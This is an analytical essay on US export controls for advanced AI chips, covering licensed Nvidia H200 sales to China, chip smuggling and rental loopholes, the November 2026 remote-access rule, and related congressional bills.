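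The rule would have annoyed many friendly governments. For example, it treated Poland, a NATO member, as a less reliable place for chips than Ireland, which is outside the alliance. Nvidia and other companies objected to the paperwork and the lost sales. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, the Trump administration called the rule "burdensome" and announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it, according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and trade risks.

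The announcement was only a press release, so the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, responding to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the decision not to enforce the rule, announced in the press release, was itself a rule. The law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent this one.

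This left exporters unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to remind them that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences under the 2023 rule.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and noted that it had "never been enforced". BIS also removed the entry for model weights. Five months earlier, Commerce had used export controls against two Anthropic models by sending the company a letter. Commerce can presumably still send such letters, but developers no longer have a published threshold for determining in advance when their weights need a licence.

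### Military, economic and safety aims

The most consistent aim of the controls has been military. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". In November 2026 it again cited weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, and added "weaponized disinformation".

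The economic aim gives officials reasons both to restrict chip sales and to allow them. The 2018 act treats American leadership in science and manufacturing as part of national security, which is a reason to keep the best chips from a rival. But Nvidia funds new chips with revenue from earlier ones, and a Chinese competitor may make a sale that Nvidia is refused. When BIS (2026) released the November rule, it said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Officials cannot fully pursue that goal while keeping tight limits on sales.

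Chip export controls address AI safety mainly as a risk of misuse by other people. One reason BIS gave for restricting high-bandwidth memory was that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. California's SB 53 covers much the same danger. The Diffusion Rule came closest to setting a safety condition, since it made chips and models available to buyers willing to accept "safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In practice, these conditions dealt mostly with protecting chips and weights from theft and diversion.

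The chip rules require a Malaysian company to get a licence to buy H100s, even for spam filtering, but do not limit how many an American company can buy or what it trains on them. BIS does not list loss of control of a model among its main reasons for the rules, and it does not make sales depend on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities.

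## Licensed sales of Nvidia chips to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. By the end of that year Trump had agreed to let China buy the H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with larger and faster memory.

### From a refusal to a share of the revenue

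The government imposed the licence requirement by letter, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government refused licences for about three months. In July, after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant them.

In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips in exchange for export licenses. He said that he had first asked for 20 percent. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published any regulation requiring the payment.

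The deal can't have raised much money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in it, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

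### The terms of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this decision into effect on 15 January. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at 15,824 and about 4,800. AMD's chip has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the first limit just high enough to include it. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits (roughly 36,000 and 8,000) and still faces a presumption of denial.

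The rule also caps a company's exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS measures both amounts in TPP, counting from the chip's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers, it could sell China up to 600,000. The cap can't shrink as the H200 ages, because it depends on all past shipments rather than current American demand. A chip made only for China, like the H20, cannot qualify under this rule because it has no American sales to count.

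The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from those orders. This is hard to certify if many new H200s are being made, since TSMC produces the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, inside the United States. BIS said in a press release that the tests would verify a chip's "performance and security", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The rule requires the laboratory to confirm only technical specifications, such as speed and memory. Testing can detect a chip that is faster than its licence allows, but it does not affect what the buyer does with the chip.

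The customer checks are meant to deal with that. Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or for weapons programmes. They must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

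These promises mostly concern what a Chinese company will do inside its own data centres. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications, but American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect anything in China.

The rule applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Oddly, this means Alibaba can seek H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, while licence applications for its data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial.

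### What China actually bought

Six months later, on 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing was a large part of the reason. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted in January that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already said China was "rejecting" the H200. By August the Chinese government was approving imports case by case, and the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity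 to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out.

Sales then increased. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

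On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export-control act to publish licensing records for Nvidia and AMD. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be nearly 18 times the quota that Biden's Diffusion Rule would have given a country like Switzerland. The true figure is somewhat different because the approvals covered a mix of chips, but they were clearly substantial.

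The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Approving them did not necessarily breach the January rule, because a company can be on that list without meeting BIS's separate definition of a military user. It is still awkward for one department to license AI chips for a company that another calls part of the Chinese military. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

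### Where the H200 and Blackwell stand

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. The announcement came a week after Huang stepped down and a day after the government issued new rules on chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

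Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping in Asia. The meeting does not appear to have changed the policy on direct sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Washington still allowed H200 sales to China case by case. Nvidia can therefore still legally sell H200s there with a licence, but it is not selling any. Blackwell sales are still very unlikely to be licensed, although until Congress acts the administration could change that by rewriting its own rule, as it did for the H200.

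### The argument for selling

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the administration's theory in July 2025, telling CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese companies can buy decent Nvidia chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei loses sales and customers who would help it find its mistakes.

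In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Huang, who spent years arguing for access to China, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country".

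China's restrictions on Nvidia's chips are some evidence that the chips hurt Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, since the government would otherwise have little reason to keep them out. But the restrictions also suggest that selling chips to keep China dependent on them can't work for long. China can let in the chips its developers most need and block the rest, which gives it the computing power without much of the dependence.

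The argument about research money is weaker. Nvidia's total revenue was already $57 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so the $2.4 billion from China a year later is too small to affect whether Nvidia can afford to design its next chip.

### The argument against selling

Opponents of the sales think the biggest shortage in China's AI industry is computing power. China has good engineers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but its factories cannot make enough advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

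Mast told a hearing in January that if Nvidia sold its chips freely to China's Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". After a classified briefing in April, he and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, wrote in a statement from that committee (2026) that controls on chips and chipmaking machines "have strengthened America's advantage". The public cannot check what they heard in the briefing. Mast has also argued, in a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, that AI chips now drive "everything taking place on the battlefields in Iran, Russia, and Ukraine".

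The opponents have the stronger argument, at least for the H200. A shipped chip adds to China's computing power as soon as it is installed, and it keeps working for years. The dependence that sales are supposed to create takes years to develop and requires the cooperation of a Chinese government that is openly trying to prevent it. The case for selling would be stronger for a chip no better than those Huawei can already supply in quantity, because selling it would take business from Huawei without giving China much that it lacked.

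### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The 15 percent share of H20 revenue looks unlawful because the 2018 act bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. The government could argue that the companies volunteered to pay, but the ban has no exception for voluntary payments, and such an exception would let officials charge for any licence.

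Many critics also cited the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour tax on exports because the tax rose with the value of the cargo rather than with the exporter's use of the harbour. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same defect. However, an H20 that went straight from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to China was arguably never "exported from any State", so the objection based on the statute is stronger.

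The administration structured the 25 percent share more carefully, as a tariff. The January rule requires exporters to send the chips through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects the tariff when they arrive. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff took effect alongside the rule and uses the same performance thresholds. On paper, this is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, and BIS charges nothing for the licence.

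The tariff is based on Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court read the section broadly enough to allow President Ford's fees on imported oil. A challenger could argue that the government brings these chips into the country only so that it can tax them on the way out, which makes the tariff an export tax in substance. It is also hard to explain how a chip that spends a few days in a laboratory before leaving for China threatens American security as an import. A court might accept these arguments, but judges have usually deferred to presidents under Section 232.

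A court may never rule on the payments. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to sue, but they got permission to sell in return for the payments and would have to keep asking the same government for licences.

Whether or not the charge is lawful, it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. A 25 percent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips comes to $600 million, if it applied to the full sale price.

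### Congress tries to take the decision back

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate put it in its defence bill for fiscal 2026, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support and negotiators took it out. The January 2026 rule has a similar provision, a promise not to delay American orders, but exporters certify their own compliance and BIS can change the rule at any time.

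Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's H200 announcement. Borrowing from the law on arms sales, the bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing AI chips for an adversary and give lawmakers 30 days to review the sale. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the draft covered processors at least as capable as the H20, but Tom's Hardware later wrote that companies could still ship the H20 itself to most buyers without a licence.

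Sacks opposed the bill. He endorsed a post on X that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the country against China, according to ArcaMax. Mast's committee approved it anyway on 21 January, 42 to 2, Roll Call (2026) reported.

A 30-day review gives Congress little power to stop a sale. To block an arms sale, both houses must pass a resolution and then, in practice, override the president's veto. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. Notification would still let lawmakers learn of sales beforehand instead of waiting for a committee chairman to publish the records.

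In July 2026 supporters moved to add the OVERWATCH Act and two related bills to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House narrowly passed its version of the defence bill, without the chip measures, by 216 votes to 212, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

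The chip measures gained support in the autumn. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls when Xi visited in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, news broke of Huang's affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chip smuggling. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to the measures on 3 December. Huang appeared before Scott's committee that day and apparently said he now supported Banks's legislation. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists in this town."

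The House text followed on 8 December and includes all three measures, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote on it within days. The text would make these changes:

- The OVERWATCH provisions would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Commerce would also have to require licences for remote access.
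- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced chips after export.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China, and would give them 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Negotiators softened its ban on servicing machines already in China to a licence requirement.

The Blackwell ban would matter more than the review, even though BIS would already refuse such sales by default. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a slower version of Blackwell, and a statutory ban would prevent him from offering one to Xi in a trade negotiation. If he signed the bill before the end of December 2026, the ban would last until June 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. The H200 could still be licensed unless Congress objected.

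Both houses still have to pass the text before this Congress ends on 3 January. Trump could veto it, but when he vetoed that year's defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days.

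## Smuggled and rented chips, and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have obtained many restricted chips without an American licence. Smugglers moved some of them into China through other countries. Others stayed in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies rented them and used them over the internet. Renting was generally legal until November 2026.

Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. There seems to be no good public estimate for rented chips alone, because rental contracts are private and nothing passes through customs when a Chinese company logs in to a server in Malaysia.

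### Counting smuggled chips

The best public evidence on smuggling is a mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese customs records. China records the country that made an import, while Taiwan records the country it ships an export to. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and someone then moves it to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China.

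Some of that gap is ordinary servers, which share a customs code with AI servers and need no licence. Nanos and colleagues, who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, think a good part of it is AI servers, because the Indonesian and Malaysian figures imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 a server, far more than an ordinary one costs. They put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

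Juniewicz makes a narrower comparison in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

SemiAnalysis also has a much larger figure, based on its own model of where every AI chip is made and where it goes. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, excluding the slower chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a separate estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

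The table converts these figures to numbers of chips to make them easier to compare. It assumes that each chip uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts and costs $31,000 to $50,000, including its share of the server and other equipment.

| Estimate | Period and route | Published figure | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | All routes, up to November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.1 million |
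| Estimate cited by Tavenner | All routes, 2024–25 | More than 450,000 chips | More than 450,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | Visible in trade statistics, 2026 | About $11 billion or more | 220,000 to 350,000 |
| Juniewicz | Malaysia only, 2024–25 | About $3 billion | 60,000 to 100,000 |

The estimates cover different years and routes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anyone can check the customs figures, but they cannot show what was in a particular box. The gigawatt figure covers the most but is the hardest to check because it depends on private sources and a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. A total in the hundreds of thousands of chips seems well supported, while a million is possible but much less certain.

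### How the chips get there

In four federal cases since 2025, prosecutors have described much the same smuggling route, which uses shell companies and false paperwork (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). In one case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said people in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day Trump said China could buy the H200.

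In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald notes that one company in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges of running a smuggling operation.

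In most of these cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any obvious use for. Suppliers could have noticed this without help from intelligence agencies. Chinese financing filings describe an online liquor seller's subsidiary selling banned Nvidia servers to a drone distributor, which then rented them out within China to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot disputes the filings. Chinese universities are another route, according to *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), which draws on Chinese government records and on trade and company data from Southeast Asia.

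### Megaspeed

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, of supplying China with both smuggled and rented chips. CNN reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), that Megaspeed grew in three years from an inactive Chinese gaming subsidiary into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, and it rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

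The evidence of smuggling is weaker than the evidence of renting. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request and found about 86,000 of its chips but not the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many were in the warehouses. If most of the missing chips were in storage, Megaspeed had well over $1 billion of equipment earning nothing, which would be odd for a company that rents out chips. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

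The Justice Department took over the investigation of Megaspeed from Commerce after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials to ask about it.

Two Chinese firms also installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to the same former executive, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, said a rack at the site was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025. How the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai remains unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026).

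Megaspeed's rental business exposed a different weakness. The licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries depends on who owns the buyer, and a lender can have a good deal of influence over a buyer without owning it. Alibaba was not Megaspeed's parent, but it reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The advice predated frontier AI models, but it still applied after the chip controls of 2022 and 2023. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to put one H100 in its own Malaysian data centre, but could rent 10,000 of them in a neighbouring data centre without a licence.

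BIS released a rule to change this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Agencies do not usually attribute their own rules to other departments, but BIS's press release described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS is still responsible for enforcing it.

The rule regulates what happens to the chip rather than declaring renting to be an export. American export rules already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can need a licence. A data centre in Japan that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company can therefore come under the rule even if the chips don't move.

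### The control on data centres

The new end-use control covers data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to such a data centre, which can be in any foreign country. The restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters or ultimate parent, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

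"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, Morrison Foerster explains. In chips, that is:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = about 760 H100s, or
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 330 chips of the B200's speed.

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so four full racks stay under the limit and a fifth exceeds it. The limit is tiny by a frontier developer's standards. At full speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that American laws use to define a frontier model. They could still do serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips about as fast as the H100. 760 H100s could do the same amount of computing in five months.

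The rule adds together the chips a customer rents in "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading them over several connected sites. Linked data centres are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. Suppose a Japanese operator rents a Chinese company 600 H100s in Osaka and 200 in Tokyo. The Osaka site supplies 9,494,400 TPP and the Tokyo site 3,164,800, each below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total of 12,659,200 exceeds the limit and the operator needs a licence.

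Data centres that already supplied this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy Nvidia's next chips, but weaker for those that plan to run their present chips until they wear out.

BIS will review applications case by case. Oddly, Alibaba faces a presumption of denial if it wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company that wants to rent Alibaba the same chips does not.

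The control also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show a user. BIS does not think these systems pose the same threat to national security.

### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

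American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt only from the five-country requirement, and only if the exporter files the required reports. Microsoft could ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it would still need one to supply more than the threshold from there to a Chinese customer.

BIS also made it harder for chip designers in countries that need licences to show a factory that their product is not a restricted AI chip. It warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American export system. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

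Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

### What a data centre must find out about its customers

BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China and the other listed places. For a data centre, this means finding out which company is paying for the chips, who owns it, where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and whether the customer will pass the computing power on to someone else. The control covers indirect access, so an operator cannot rent 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean reseller and ignore the reseller's customers.

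An honest operator can do most of this by checking company registers and asking a few awkward questions. But a customer can deceive the operator in many ways, such as registering a new company in Dubai with a local director or having a friendly business sign the contract. Operators also have little reason to look closely at a customer that pays on time.

The exemption for recommender systems will be even harder to police. A company such as ByteDance needs chips both to recommend videos and to train chatbots, and it can switch the same chips between the two within a day. The operator can see how much electricity the chips use but usually cannot see what they are computing, and customers have good reasons to keep their data and programs private.

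A Chinese company could also rent 300 Blackwell chips from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them reaching the threshold. This would work poorly for training one very large model, since the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished model, because each site can answer different users' questions.

The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data centre in Virginia has not left the country, so there is no export or foreign transfer for the rule to regulate. American officials can watch a Chinese tenant most easily in the United States, but leaving out these data centres makes the restriction on Malaysia look rather arbitrary.

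### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which negotiators have put into the House text of the annual defence bill, deals with smuggling. Under the version introduced in 2025, companies would have to equip advanced chips with location verification before exporting them, starting six months after the bill became law. Companies would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be.

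One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a secret key and send it back. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so no chip there can answer in less than about 25 milliseconds. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water, can answer in one or two. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since the network may be busy.

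Location verification would have been useful with Megaspeed, because Nvidia could have checked remotely where the 50,000 missing chips were instead of sending people to warehouses. Nvidia has already developed location software, but installing it is optional, so smugglers would not install it.

A smuggler can also avoid a location check by keeping the chip off the internet. The lack of a response would be suspicious, but an inspector would still have to find out whether the chip was in China, in a warehouse or broken. Someone might extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer the check from another machine. Chips smuggled years ago may never get the software. Location checks don't address renting, since a chip that Alibaba rents in Johor is where its owner says it is. Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology presents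 such checks as useful for enforcement but limited, which seems right.

### A law on remote access, and people to enforce it

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS firmer authority over chip rentals. The 2018 export-control act covers exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill would add remote access to that list, so BIS could require a licence for the rental service itself, including when the chips are in the United States.

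The bill would also make BIS's legal position less awkward. An operator challenging the November rule could cite BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions against it. Morrison Foerster already describes some of BIS's current claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies as "significant but contestable". The 2018 act shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits over its decisions, but companies that relied on its published advice have a fair complaint.

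Neither bill would achieve much without more investigators. BIS had a budget of about $191 million for all its work in fiscal 2024, about 4 percent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia servers. For years it had one export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised its budget to about $235 million for fiscal 2026, considerably less than the administration had requested. American officials will now have to read every licence application from the five new countries and visit data centres in countries they can enter only by invitation.

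Hiring more inspectors may be the best value of the three proposals. An official who had visited Bangkok could have asked where the electricity for $2.5 billion of servers would come from.

### The case for letting China rent

Industry objects to both the rule's details and the whole idea. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, and that operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers. The rule's "see-through" provision also prevents companies from avoiding the control by building American chips into a foreign-made product.

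Patel and colleagues oppose cutting off all remote access, although they support some restrictions on China and think something like Biden's Diffusion Rule would make the most sense. They argue that renting chips to Chinese developers sends profits to American companies, lets the United States monitor those developers and makes China slightly less eager to use its own chips. The United States could also cut off a rented chip almost immediately, which it cannot do with a chip in Shanghai.

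That last point makes renting clearly preferable to smuggling from an American point of view. But a customer that has finished training a model can copy the weights home, and switching off the chips after that does not get them back. A trillion weights at one byte each take a little over two hours to download on an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

The claim about monitoring is weaker. A Singaporean company renting out chips in Malaysia had no duty to tell the US government what its customers were doing, and American officials had trouble even locating Megaspeed's chips. BIS could fix this by licensing rentals on condition that the operator keeps records and admits inspectors. The rule could end renting or only bring it under supervision, depending on how BIS decides the applications.

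John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step" and said that the most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). By then, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, though not of the most advanced ones.

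### The first three weeks

Suppliers reacted before BIS could process any licences. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects.

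This caution goes beyond the rule, which requires licences and exempts American-owned buyers from the five-country requirement. But suppliers that have just watched the Megaspeed affair have little reason to risk misjudging a customer themselves. Some of the caution may fade once BIS starts granting licences.

Data-centre operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Selling them within Malaysia or Thailand now generally requires a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned. Smugglers will readily buy from any seller who does not ask for a licence, so the crackdown on renting could make chips easier to smuggle for a while.

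## What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Supporters of the chip controls claim that the controls leave Chinese developers with less computing power, and that this delays China's frontier models. The first claim could be true without the second, since China could make up for a chip shortage with better software, or fall behind mainly because its AI companies have less money. The evidence for a shortage is much stronger than the evidence that the shortage explains the delay.

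### How much computing power China has

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs records roughly show where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records and data on Chinese production to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips, but many of them are slow.

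Other estimates of the American advantage range between 5:1 and 9:1. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the United States about 75 percent of the performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly 7:1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at 9:1.

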